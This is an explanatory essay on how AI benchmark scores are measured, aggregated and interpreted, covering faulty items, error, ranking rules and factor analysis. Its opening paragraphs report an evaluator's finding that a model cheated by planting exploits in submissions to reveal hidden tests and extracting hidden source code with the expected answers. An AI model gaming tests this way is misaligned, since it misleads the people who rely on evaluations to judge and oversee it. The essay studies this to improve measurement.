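METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same type of harness. In one task, Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

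METR's estimate of Sol's 50% time horizon depends on how it scores the runs in which Sol cheated. Counting them as failures, METR's usual rule, gives 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

A model's success rate depends on how the tester counts runs in which it cheats. Suppose a model makes six runs at one task. It solves the task properly in two, cheats in three and fails without cheating in one. Its success rate is 2 out of 6 (33%) if cheating counts as failure, 5 out of 6 (83%) if cheating counts as success, and 2 out of 3 (67%) if the tester discards the cheating runs.

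The 33% is the chance that a run ends in a legitimate solution, given how the model actually behaves. It could be low because the model can't do the task, or because it cheats on tasks it could have done. The 83% is the chance of getting past the grader by any means, which might interest someone worried about models defeating automatic checks. The 67% is the success rate among runs without cheating. It also estimates how often the model would succeed if it never cheated, but only if the discarded runs would otherwise have gone about as well as the others. That assumption is doubtful because a model might cheat mostly when it is stuck.

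If the model had cheated in all six runs, the rules would give 0%, 100% and no result. METR had the same problem on several long tasks, where discarding the cheating runs left no data. Much of the information about long horizons comes from those tasks, and losing it helps explain why the interval extends to 11,400 hours.

On Harding and Sharadin's account of capability, the three cheating runs are missing data, because the model wasn't trying to solve the task. If it had tried, it might have failed all three or succeeded in all three, so its success rate when it tries could be anywhere from 33% to 83%. By the same reasoning, and sampling error aside, 11.3 hours is more like a low estimate of what Sol can do than a central one. The high estimate is of little use because it is far above METR's 16-hour limit.

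METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research tasks. This seems reasonable, but METR based it mainly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, rather than on the time horizon.

METR believes that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the tasks can also influence how often the same model cheats, so a tester could change all three numbers by rewriting the instructions.

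### Faulty items

Since repeated runs don't expose a faulty item, somebody has to inspect the items, and which ones they choose affects what they find.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 items, each based on a problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to change the project's code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems. Even so, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of the audited items. Some tests were too strict. One of them imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for extra features. One item described a single bug, but its tests covered three.

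OpenAI audited only the 138 items that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently over 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found faults in 82 items, which is 59.4% of those audited and 16.4% of all 500 in the benchmark. Starting from a model's failures is a good way to find tests that reject correct work, but it tends to miss tests that accept bad work, because the model passes those.

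If nobody could pass those 82 items, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, not far above the record of 80.9% at the time. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that should have been almost impossible. In one case the tests required a parameter that the problem description didn't call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of the original fixes from memory. Such items partly test whether a model has seen the solution, so faulty tests and leaked answers together can distort a score more than either would alone.

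OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of the flagged tasks broken, while human engineers found 249. These are 27.4% and 34.1% of the public tasks, but the other 445 did not get the same review.

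The best models had passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, or about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right, at most 482 tasks were sound, so at least 105 of those passes were on broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lenient that they accepted incomplete work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code.

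A similar share of FrontierMath's problems had errors, although expert mathematicians wrote and vetted them. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. These 147 problems were 42% of the original 350 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026).

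| Benchmark | Items | Basis for closer review | Found faulty | Share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 that o3 didn't solve consistently | 82 | 16.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 286 that an automated filter flagged | 200 or 249 | 27.4% or 34.1% |
| FrontierMath | 350 | AI-assisted review of the benchmark | 147 | 42% |

The reviews covered different shares of the items and used different standards for what counts as a fault, so FrontierMath isn't necessarily the worst of the three. Scores from before and after a correction also aren't directly comparable.

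### How much error a score carries

Suppose a model passes 70 of 100 items, and that the items are sound and independent of each other. Treating them as a random sample from a large pool of similar items, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.046$$

or about 4.6 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from about 61% to 79%. If a second model scores 65% on its own separate sample of 100 items, the standard error of the difference is about 6.6 points, so the 5-point lead could easily be chance.

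Giving both models the same items usually makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the leader passes eight items that the other model fails, and fails three that the other passes. The difference is still 5 points, but its standard error is only about 3.3 points, because the items on which the models agree no longer add noise. Even so, a lead of about 1.5 standard errors is not very convincing.

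The formula underestimates the error when items are related, as they often are. For example, the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 projects, and a model that has learned one project well will tend to pass many of its items. If 100 items come in 20 groups of five, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is $1 + (5-1) \times 0.5 = 3$ times as large. The standard error rises from 4.6 to 7.9 points, as if the test had only 33 independent items. One remedy is a clustered bootstrap, in which the tester repeatedly draws whole groups at random and recalculates the score to see how much it varies. Jo and Wilson do this with groups made up of several rewordings of the same question.

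Sampling of items is only one source of error. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and other psychologists developed for human tests, splits the variance of a score into parts from different sources. Ignoring the ways the sources interact, the variance of an average score is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{n_i n_r} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{grader}}}{n_g} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{harness}}}{n_h}$$

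where $n_i$ is the number of items, $n_r$ the number of runs per item, and $n_g$ and $n_h$ the numbers of graders and harnesses that the tester uses across the whole test. Each $\sigma^2$ is the variance from one source.

METR's results for GPT-5 allow an estimate of the first two parts. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third and has mixed results on the rest. If it passes the mixed tasks half the time, the item variance is about 0.167 and the run variance about 0.083. One run on each of 100 such tasks then has a standard error of 5.0 points. Running each task six times reduces it only to 4.2, while using those 600 runs on 600 different tasks would reduce it to 2.0. But writing a new task costs much more than repeating an old one, which probably explains why testers often settle for repeats.

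Adding items doesn't reduce the error from the grader or the harness. If the choice of harness typically shifts a score by 5 points, a 10,000-item test run in one harness still has an error of about 5 points as a measure of the model's performance across harnesses. In the twelve ARC-AGI-3 scores, about 85% of the total variation comes from the harness, 8% from reasoning effort, and 7% from the interaction between the two plus chance differences between runs. ARC Prize chose two very different harnesses and ran each setting once, so these percentages don't carry over to other benchmarks.

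Which error terms to include depends on the claim. A claim about how a model does on these 100 items in this harness needs only the terms for runs and grading, while a claim about coding in general also needs the terms for items and harness. Jo and Wilson add that many of these effects are systematic shifts, which averaging won't remove if every run uses the same prompt and settings. A tester can either vary the settings or fix them and limit the claim to those settings.

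The formula also assumes that testers report whatever result they get. According to TNW, OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have a few percentage points of noise. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use "benchmaxxing" to mean rerunning an evaluation under different conditions until the score improves. Even if the conditions stay the same, picking the best run inflates the score. If the standard deviation between runs is 2 points, the best of five will be about 2.3 points too high on average.

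## How scores on different tasks are combined

Suppose a tester runs two models on two tasks, with enough items and repeats that chance hardly affects the scores. Model A scores 90 on the first task and 20 on the second, and model B scores 60 and 45. A leaderboard lists one number per model, and which model ranks higher depends on how the tester combines the scores.

### Means and what they trade

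The usual method is an arithmetic mean, with or without weights. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of model $i$ on task $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight of that task, with the weights adding up to 1, the combined score is

$$\bar{s}_i = \sum_j w_j s_{ij}$$

With equal weights, A gets 55 and B gets 52.5. Equal weighting treats a point on either task as worth the same, so A's 30-point lead on the first task outweighs its 25-point deficit on the second. If the first task has weight $w$ and the second has weight $1 - w$, A gets $20 + 70w$ and B gets $45 + 15w$, so A leads only when $w$ is above about 0.45. A tester who gives the first task 40% of the weight and one who gives it 50% would publish opposite rankings from the same data.

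Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, question whether a strong result on one task should make up for a weak result on another at all. The geometric mean allows it, but on worse terms as the weak score gets lower:

$$g_i = \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{n} s_{ij}\Big)^{1/n}$$

A now gets $\sqrt{90 \times 20} \approx 42.4$ and B gets 52.0. The same percentage change in either task's score has the same effect on the combined score, so for A, gaining one point on the second task helps as much as gaining 4.5 points on the first. This method makes sense if every job requires both skills. If the scores are success rates for two independent steps, A completes both steps in 18% of jobs and B in 27%.

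The geometric mean can rank two models differently depending on whether the tester counts successes or failures. A fails 10% of the time on one task and 80% on the other, with a geometric mean of 28.3, while B fails 40% and 55% of the time, with a geometric mean of 46.9. A lower failure rate is better, so A leads, but B leads when the tester counts successes. The arithmetic mean gives the same order either way.

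Some tasks have different units or very different spreads of scores. Testers often standardise these before averaging, by subtracting the mean score on the task and dividing by the standard deviation:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij} - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

A lead of one standard deviation on one task then offsets a deficit of one standard deviation on another. But $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ depend on which models are compared. With only A and B, the standardised averages tie. Adding a model that scores 10 and 30 puts B ahead, because the wider spread on the first task shrinks A's advantage there. If the added model scores 75 and 5 instead, A comes out ahead.

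Artificial Analysis uses a fixed range to convert the one part of its index that isn't a percentage. AA-Briefcase, its benchmark of office projects, produces an Elo rating, which depends on how a model's work compares with other models' work. The index subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. AA-Briefcase and FrontierCode each have a weight of 15%, so 100 Elo points count as much as 5 percentage points on FrontierCode, or between six and seven of its 132 tasks. Similar comparisons can be made throughout the index. Terminal-Bench, with 66 tasks, and HLE-Diamond, with 1,000 questions, each have a weight of 10%, so passing one more Terminal-Bench task counts as much as answering about 15 more HLE-Diamond questions correctly.

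Elo ratings can shift as testers add models or refit the data. To keep old totals stable, Artificial Analysis freezes a model's rating for the index when it adds the model. As Raschka notes, the official total can therefore differ from the average of a model's current category scores.

Some comparisons don't depend on these choices. A third model that scores 92 and 46 outscores both A and B on each task, so it ranks first by every method above, with any positive weights.

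### Ranks and win rates

A tester who doubts that points on different tasks are comparable can ignore them and use only the order of the models on each task. The Borda count, which dates from 1781, gives a model one point for each rival it beats on each task. If $r_{ij}$ is the rank of model $i$ on task $j$ among $m$ models, its total is

$$b_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} (m - r_{ij})$$

Dividing $b_i$ by $n(m-1)$ gives the model's average win rate against the other models. Its average rank is $m - b_i/n$. Without ties, $b_i$, average win rate and average rank all put the models in the same order.

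Ranks ignore the size of the gap between scores. A model ranks one place above another whether it scores 0.1 points higher or 40, unless other models score in between. The number of places between two models therefore depends on which other models are in the comparison.

When a model gets one point for each model it beats on each task, adding models can change which of the existing ones leads. In a new example, model A beats model B on tasks 1 and 2 and loses to it on task 3, so A leads by 2 points to 1. Two more models, C and D, then join the comparison and rank below B on every task. The order is now A, B, C, D on the first two tasks and B, C, D, A on the third. A gets 3, 3 and 0 points, for a total of 6, while B gets 2, 2 and 3, for a total of 7. B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed.

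This happens with real models too. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) used results from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. For world history, the researchers ranked 15 models by their average rank on accuracy, running time and output length. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3 Opus dropped to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. They found reversals like this in 44 of the 57 subjects.

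Rofin and colleagues started with two random systems from the GLUE leaderboard, added others one at a time until all 30 were included, and counted how often an addition changed the order of the original two. Over 50 repeats, the order changed an average of about eight times per run under the Borda count and never under the arithmetic or geometric mean. On SuperGLUE, three of the five voting rules they compared picked a different winner from the arithmetic mean. One of the three was plurality, which counts only first places.

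### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no alternative to the Borda count can avoid all such problems. He considered rules that turn the rankings of several voters into one group ranking. For a benchmark, the tasks are the voters and the models are the candidates. With at least two tasks and three models, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of task rankings.
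- Social ordering: the result is a complete ranking with no cycles.
- Weak Pareto: a model that beats another on every task ranks above it overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.
- Non-dictatorship: no single task always decides the overall order, whatever happens on the others.

The Borda count fails independence, as the example with C and D shows. Pairwise majority, which puts A above B if A wins on more tasks, satisfies independence but can produce a cycle, in which no ranking agrees with every majority. Gordienko and colleagues found one in MMLU's formal logic questions when comparing models on three measures instead of on tasks. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and output length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and output length.

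The theorem implies that each rule breaks a condition for some possible set of rankings. A particular benchmark may never produce such a set, so its leaderboard won't necessarily go wrong.

Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use rankings alone, so it doesn't apply to an arithmetic mean of raw scores, which also uses the margins. If A's mean is above B's, adding C can't change that, since neither mean depends on C. But using the margins requires assuming that points on different tasks are comparable. Suppose the tester in the first example rescores the second task out of 200. A then has 90 and 40, for a mean of 65, and B has 60 and 90, for a mean of 75. B now has the higher mean, although the order on each task hasn't changed.

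Expressing every score as a percentage puts the scores in the same range, but it doesn't establish that a point on one task is worth as much as a point on another. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, point out that improvement may be easier on one task than another, in which case an average gives more credit for progress on the easier task. The tester has to justify the relative value of points on different tasks with something besides the scores, such as prices or a statistical model of one underlying ability. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Efficiency*, an unweighted sum of item scores captures all the information about ability under the simplest such model, but not under a model in which some items separate strong from weak systems better than others.

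### Diversity against stability

Arrow's theorem does not estimate how far a real ranking would move. Zhang and Hardt tried to measure this for seven benchmarks that rank models by average score and eleven that rank them by win rate. They define diversity as how much the ranking of the models differs between tasks, from 0 when all tasks give the same ranking to 1 when the rankings look random. They define sensitivity as how far the overall ranking can move under changes they consider irrelevant.

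For benchmarks based on win rates, Zhang and Hardt added weaker models. They ranked the top 20% of models, then searched the other 80% for the group whose addition changed that ranking the most. For benchmarks based on averages, they replaced some of the correct answers in a task's key with random ones. This moves every model's score toward chance in the same proportion, so the order on that task stays the same.

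The more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. The correlation between diversity and the share of model pairs that could swap places was 0.96 for averages and 0.61 for win rates. SuperGLUE, whose tasks are fairly similar, had a diversity of 0.13, and up to 12% of pairs could swap places. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which mixed common sense, mathematics and science, had a diversity of 0.82 and a share of up to 54%.

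The result for averages is less surprising than it sounds. Replacing 90% of a task's answers with random ones shrinks every gap between models on that task to a tenth, which affects the ranking in the same way as cutting the task's weight to a tenth. Zhang and Hardt allowed the search to randomise about 99% of the answers, which is equivalent to cutting the weight about a hundredfold, and few people would call that change irrelevant. Weights also almost inevitably matter more when tasks rank models differently, because if all tasks gave the same ranking, no positive weights could change it.

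A milder version of their test is more informative. When they kept at least half of each task's answers intact, no task's weight could change by more than a factor of two relative to another's. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, 13% of model pairs could still swap order, and one model could move about 45 places within the top 100. Those 100 came from several thousand entries, so many of them probably had nearly equal averages. But people usually consult a leaderboard to choose among the top models, and a modest disagreement about weights could change which one they choose.

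### Rankings with structure

Gordienko and colleagues argue that Arrow's first condition may demand too much, because real tests don't produce every conceivable combination of rankings. They describe three patterns of rankings under which pairwise majority never produces a cycle and meets all of Arrow's other conditions. In their analysis, the voters are measures of performance, such as accuracy and speed, rather than tasks.

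The first pattern is single-peakedness, where the models can be arranged in a line, perhaps from small to large, so that each measure has one best model and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side. The second is group separability, where any set of three or more models can be split into two parts so that every measure ranks all of one part above all of the other, though measures may differ on which part is higher. Either pattern guarantees a consistent ranking if the number of measures is odd. The third is near-consensus, where any two measures order at most one pair of models differently.

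Single-peakedness is the most interesting of these because it allows measures to disagree even about which model is best. On MMLU's questions about human aging, three GPT models were ranked by accuracy, running time and output length, and each measure had a different model first. The rankings were still single-peaked, and GPT-4-0613 beat each of the other two models on two of the three measures.

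Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures. In 46.5% of them, at least one pattern held for all 57 subjects. When they took each subject separately, pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking in 93.7% of cases, compared with 66.6% for random rankings.

Those figures are probably too favorable. Four of the six measures were variants of accuracy, so their rankings mostly agreed. With one accuracy measure and two efficiency measures, the share of consistent rankings fell to 80.8%. Most of the sets also contained only three to five models, and the patterns were less common in larger sets. On OpenML, a collection of machine learning datasets, only four of 80 datasets had one of the patterns, although 40 gave a consistent ranking.

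Arrow's theorem therefore doesn't prove that models can't be ranked sensibly. Pairwise majority can work when the data has enough structure, and testers can check whether theirs does. But Gordienko and colleagues mostly studied different measures of performance on the same questions, so their findings may not apply to the nine benchmarks in a broad index.

### Revisions of the Artificial Analysis index

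Artificial Analysis lists nine versions of its Intelligence Index between January and November 2026. Version 4.0, released in January, dropped three benchmarks and added tests of office work, factual knowledge and physics. These changes moved Claude Opus 4.5 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. For the previous version, Aigazine reported scores of 73 for both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and 70 for Claude Opus 4.5. For version 4.0, The Decoder reported 50 for GPT-5.2, 49 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 48 for Gemini 3 Pro.

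One reason for this revision was that the best models had nearly mastered some of the old tests, so those tests no longer separated them. Another, according to a researcher quoted by VentureBeat, was a shift from testing recall to testing economically useful work. The drop from 73 to 50 therefore mixes the effects of a technical problem with those of a judgment about what is valuable.

Version 4.1 followed in June. Artificial Analysis published the new scores. Most of the old scores below come from a recent copy in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), and the one for Kimi K2.6 comes from another in LMLearning's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026).

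| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Approximate fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | 5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 | 11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 | 7 or 8 |

Some models' scores fell twice as much as others', so readers can't convert old scores to new ones by subtracting a fixed amount. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 2.5 points behind Kimi K2.6 to a point ahead. The copied lists don't give effort settings for these two models, so a difference in settings could explain part of that reversal.

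Version 4.1 replaced two benchmarks, removed another and changed the category weights from 25% each to 34% for agents, 24% each for coding and scientific reasoning, and 18% for general. Applying those new weights to Mistral Large 4's category scores on version 5 would raise its total from 26.0 to 27.2, which gives a rough idea of how much the weights alone can affect a score. For this model, at least, a weight change of that size matters much less than the content changes in June probably did.

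Smaller revisions can also change scores. In August, Artificial Analysis released version 4.1.1, which updated one benchmark and replaced the models that grade some of the answers. Scores rose slightly, and the rankings stayed mostly the same.

### An average as a declared judgement

A tester can defend an average without claiming that it measures intelligence. On this view, the weights reflect how much someone cares about each task, and the total shows how well each model does by that standard.

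Suppose a company has 300 jobs a month like the first task in the opening example and 700 like the second, and saves $10 for each job a model completes. Model A would complete 410 jobs and model B 495, so B would save more. If each job of the first kind saved $30 instead, A would save $9,500 and B $8,550. Because the company can value both tasks in dollars, it can use the weighted average without a theory of general ability.

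This seems right for the company, but it's harder to apply to a public index, whose readers have different jobs and different costs. In the Artificial Analysis index, for example, accuracy on the AA-Omniscience benchmark counts for 10% of the score, and avoiding hallucinations (confident false answers) on the same benchmark counts for 5%. At those weights, one more point of accuracy makes up for two more points of hallucination. A novelist looking for ideas might accept that trade-off, but a hospital probably wouldn't.

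Artificial Analysis publishes its weights, so a hospital can recalculate the index with its own. Artificial Analysis says the index may not suit every use, but claims it is more useful for comparing language models than any other metric. That could be true even if there were no single ability behind the nine benchmarks. The word "Intelligence" in the index's name suggests that there is such an ability, which the choice of weights can't support.

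### Ranges and partial orders

Readers who disagree about the exact weights may still agree on a range. If they all think the first task in the opening example deserves between 50% and 80% of the weight, A leads B whichever weight in that range they choose. If they would accept anything from 30% to 60%, the order depends on the weight chosen, and a tester could report that it changes at 45%.

The same method works for a total. Suppose each category of the Artificial Analysis index could reasonably have a weight between 15% and 35%. Mistral Large 4 would then score anywhere from 22.0 to 30.1. If another model's range overlapped this one, the tester would have to compare the two models at the same weights, since one could still score higher under every permitted set of weights.

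A partial order uses no weights. It ranks one model above another only when the first dominates the second, meaning it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. The model that scores 92 and 46 dominates both A and B, while A and B remain unranked relative to each other. This satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except the requirement of a complete ranking. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (Rodemann and Blocher, 2024) uses partial orders for this reason when comparing algorithms that search for the best solution to a problem.

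However, a partial order may leave most pairs of models unranked. If nine benchmarks ordered two models independently and at random, one model would dominate the other only once in 256 comparisons. Dominance is more common in practice, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. But each additional benchmark can break a dominance relation, and so can a 0.1-point difference that is only noise. A tester can reduce the effect of noise by treating differences within the margin of error as ties.

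Gordienko and colleagues suggest a compromise when pairwise majority gives no consistent ranking. The tester checks whether one model beats every other by a majority. If none does, the tester reports a shortlist, which is the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Of the 40 OpenML datasets without a consistent ranking, 21 had a single winner and 18 had a shortlist smaller than the full set of models. Someone choosing from a shortlist can then use whichever criterion matters most for the job, such as accuracy.

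## Whether many benchmarks measure one ability

A language model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, even when the tasks have little in common. If a single ability produces all the scores, an index can estimate it, and the exact weight given to each benchmark matters much less. But scores can rise and fall together for other reasons, and the correlations alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

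### From correlations to a factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found the same pattern in people. Scores on quite different mental tests correlated positively, and he proposed that one quantity, general intelligence or *g*, accounts for this. Psychologists call a set of all-positive correlations a positive manifold. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) gives the average correlation between cognitive tests in people as about 0.45 to 0.50.

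Factor analysis starts from the correlations and looks for a few unobserved variables that could produce them. The simplest version has one factor. If $z_{ij}$ is the score of model $i$ on test $j$, standardised to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then

$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j f_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $f_i$ is the model's position on the factor, $\lambda_j$ (the loading) is how strongly the test reflects the factor, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything specific to that test, including chance. If the specific parts are unrelated to each other and to the factor, tests $j$ and $k$ have a correlation of $\lambda_j \lambda_k$.

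Suppose three tests have correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on a single factor reproduce all three, since each correlation is the product of two loadings (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, for example). This isn't much evidence for a factor, because three loadings can usually fit three correlations exactly. Four tests have six correlations but only four loadings, so one factor can fail to fit them. For example, two coding tests might correlate more strongly with each other than their loadings allow, which would require a second factor.

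Many studies of AI models use principal component analysis, a related method that finds the weighted sum of scores with the most variance. Unlike factor analysis, it doesn't separate the variance that tests share from the variance specific to each test, so percentages from the two methods aren't directly comparable. If $p$ tests all correlate at $r$, the first component accounts for this share of the total variance:

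$$\frac{1 + (p-1)r}{p}$$

For twelve tests that correlate at $r = 0.79$, one component explains about 81% of the variance. Reporting that one component explains 80% of the variance in twelve benchmarks therefore mostly restates that the benchmarks correlate strongly, and adds little further evidence for a general ability.

Analysts also have to decide how many factors to keep. A common method, parallel analysis, generates random data with the same number of models and tests, and keeps only the factors that explain more variance than the corresponding factors in the random data.

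### One large factor in model scores

In March 2024, Ilić and Gignac downloaded the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were slight variations on each other, so they removed near-copies, which left 591. They found positive correlations across 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the mean correlation was 0.73, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Both figures are higher than is typical for people. Ilić and Gignac also found a smaller factor for knowledge and reading, and they left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or just learned expertise.

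Other samples give similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks published by Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76. The researchers considered this partly a weakness of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

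Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis of the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and all the benchmarks that contributed most to it had positive weights. The second was borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch AI filled in many missing scores using the most similar models, which makes it harder to know how seriously to take such a small component.

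Results differ more on what remains after the first factor. Zhu cites one study that found three factors across 29 models and another that found eight across 60. The two studies used different benchmarks and different rules for keeping factors. A large first factor appears in most of this research, but that doesn't rule out other factors.

### A structural test and a predictive test

Zhu examined whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work, measure something that general benchmarks miss. Zhu took scores on twelve benchmarks from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026. Four of the benchmarks were economic: GDPval, which compares models' work on professional tasks; Terminal-Bench v2.1; and two tests in which a model uses tools to help a simulated customer. Only 96 model configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning or effort setting, had scores on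 all twelve.

Zhu wrote down four hypotheses and their thresholds about an hour before capturing the data, but did not deposit the plan publicly until afterwards. Zhu reports that two of the hypotheses failed.

The mean correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79.4% of the total variance. Its eigenvalue, which measures its size in units of one benchmark's variance, was 9.53 out of a possible 12. Random data rarely produced a first eigenvalue above 1.79. The second component's eigenvalue was 0.91, below the 1.57 that parallel analysis required, so by this structural test there was no separate economic factor.

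When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, after adjusting for release date, the economic benchmarks loaded mainly on one of them. But AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, had a loading of 0.69 on that factor, higher than two of the four economic benchmarks, so there is only weak support for calling it an economic factor.

For the predictive test, Zhu predicted each benchmark's scores from the other eleven, testing only on models left out of the fitting. The table shows the average results for the four economic benchmarks, using the best learning method for each set of predictors.

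| Predictors | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Release date and scale | 46% |
| Average of the other benchmarks | 77% |
| First factor alone | 11% |
| Three factors | 81% |
| Three factors plus details of the model | 80% |

Three factors predicted slightly better than the average did. With ridge regression, a linear method that discourages extreme weights, their mean squared error on standardised scores was 0.037 lower (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), a reduction of about a sixth. So several factors helped with prediction even though the structural test kept only one.

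One test requires a second factor to explain more variance than expected in random data, which is difficult with only 96 configurations. The other requires only a statistically detectable improvement in prediction, which can be too small to meet the first standard.

The improvement also depends on the learning method. With random forests and gradient boosting, two methods based on decision trees, three factors did worse than the average, by 0.23 and 0.18. Zhu trusts the linear methods more because they made smaller errors, which seems reasonable for such a small sample. But the original plan didn't specify a method, so this evidence for extra dimensions is fairly weak.

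The result also doesn't show that economic benchmarks are special. With ridge regression, three factors improved the predictions for the other eight benchmarks by 0.048 on average, which was more than for the four economic ones. When Zhu predicted one economic benchmark, the other three were still among the predictors. Zhu didn't run the sharper test of removing all four together.

Used alone, the first factor explained only 11% of the variance, so the single index that predicted well was a plain average. Zhu notes that these data only weakly determine the leading direction of the factor solution. A factor can account for most of the shared variance in an analysis without giving a good score for each model.

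### Benchmarks with the same name

Freiesleben's proposal to check a reasoning benchmark against other tests uses two standard ideas from psychology. A test has convergent validity to the extent that its scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same concept. It has discriminant validity to the extent that these correlations are stronger than its correlations with tests of different concepts.

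In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues applied both ideas to 56 benchmarks, which they ran on 53 models. They labelled each benchmark by what its makers claimed it measured, such as "reasoning", "knowledge" or "bias". They then dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four with formatting problems, leaving 48.

Capability benchmarks meant to measure the same ability mostly correlated with each other, but their scores didn't distinguish that ability from others. Reasoning benchmarks, for instance, correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as with each other. Summarisation was the exception to this pattern.

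Desai and colleagues also compared two statistical models of answers to individual questions, one that gave each AI model a single ability for a pair of benchmarks and one that gave it a separate ability for each. They measured how well these predicted held-out answers by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Using separate abilities raised AUC by only 0.011 on average for a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks.

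By contrast, safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often correlated weakly, and sometimes negatively. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof that the benchmarks are bad, since bias or refusal may include several behaviours. They also found a strong trade-off, in which models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones too. So even if one ability explains most capability scores, the positive correlations between those scores don't extend to everything people want to know about a model.

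In a joint analysis, a shared format, such as multiple choice or free responses graded by a language model, predicted the correlation between two benchmarks better (coefficient 0.275) than a shared concept did (0.138). Some of what looks like a common ability may therefore be skill at a particular kind of test.

BBQ's label as a benchmark of social bias is misleading, because accuracy on it correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

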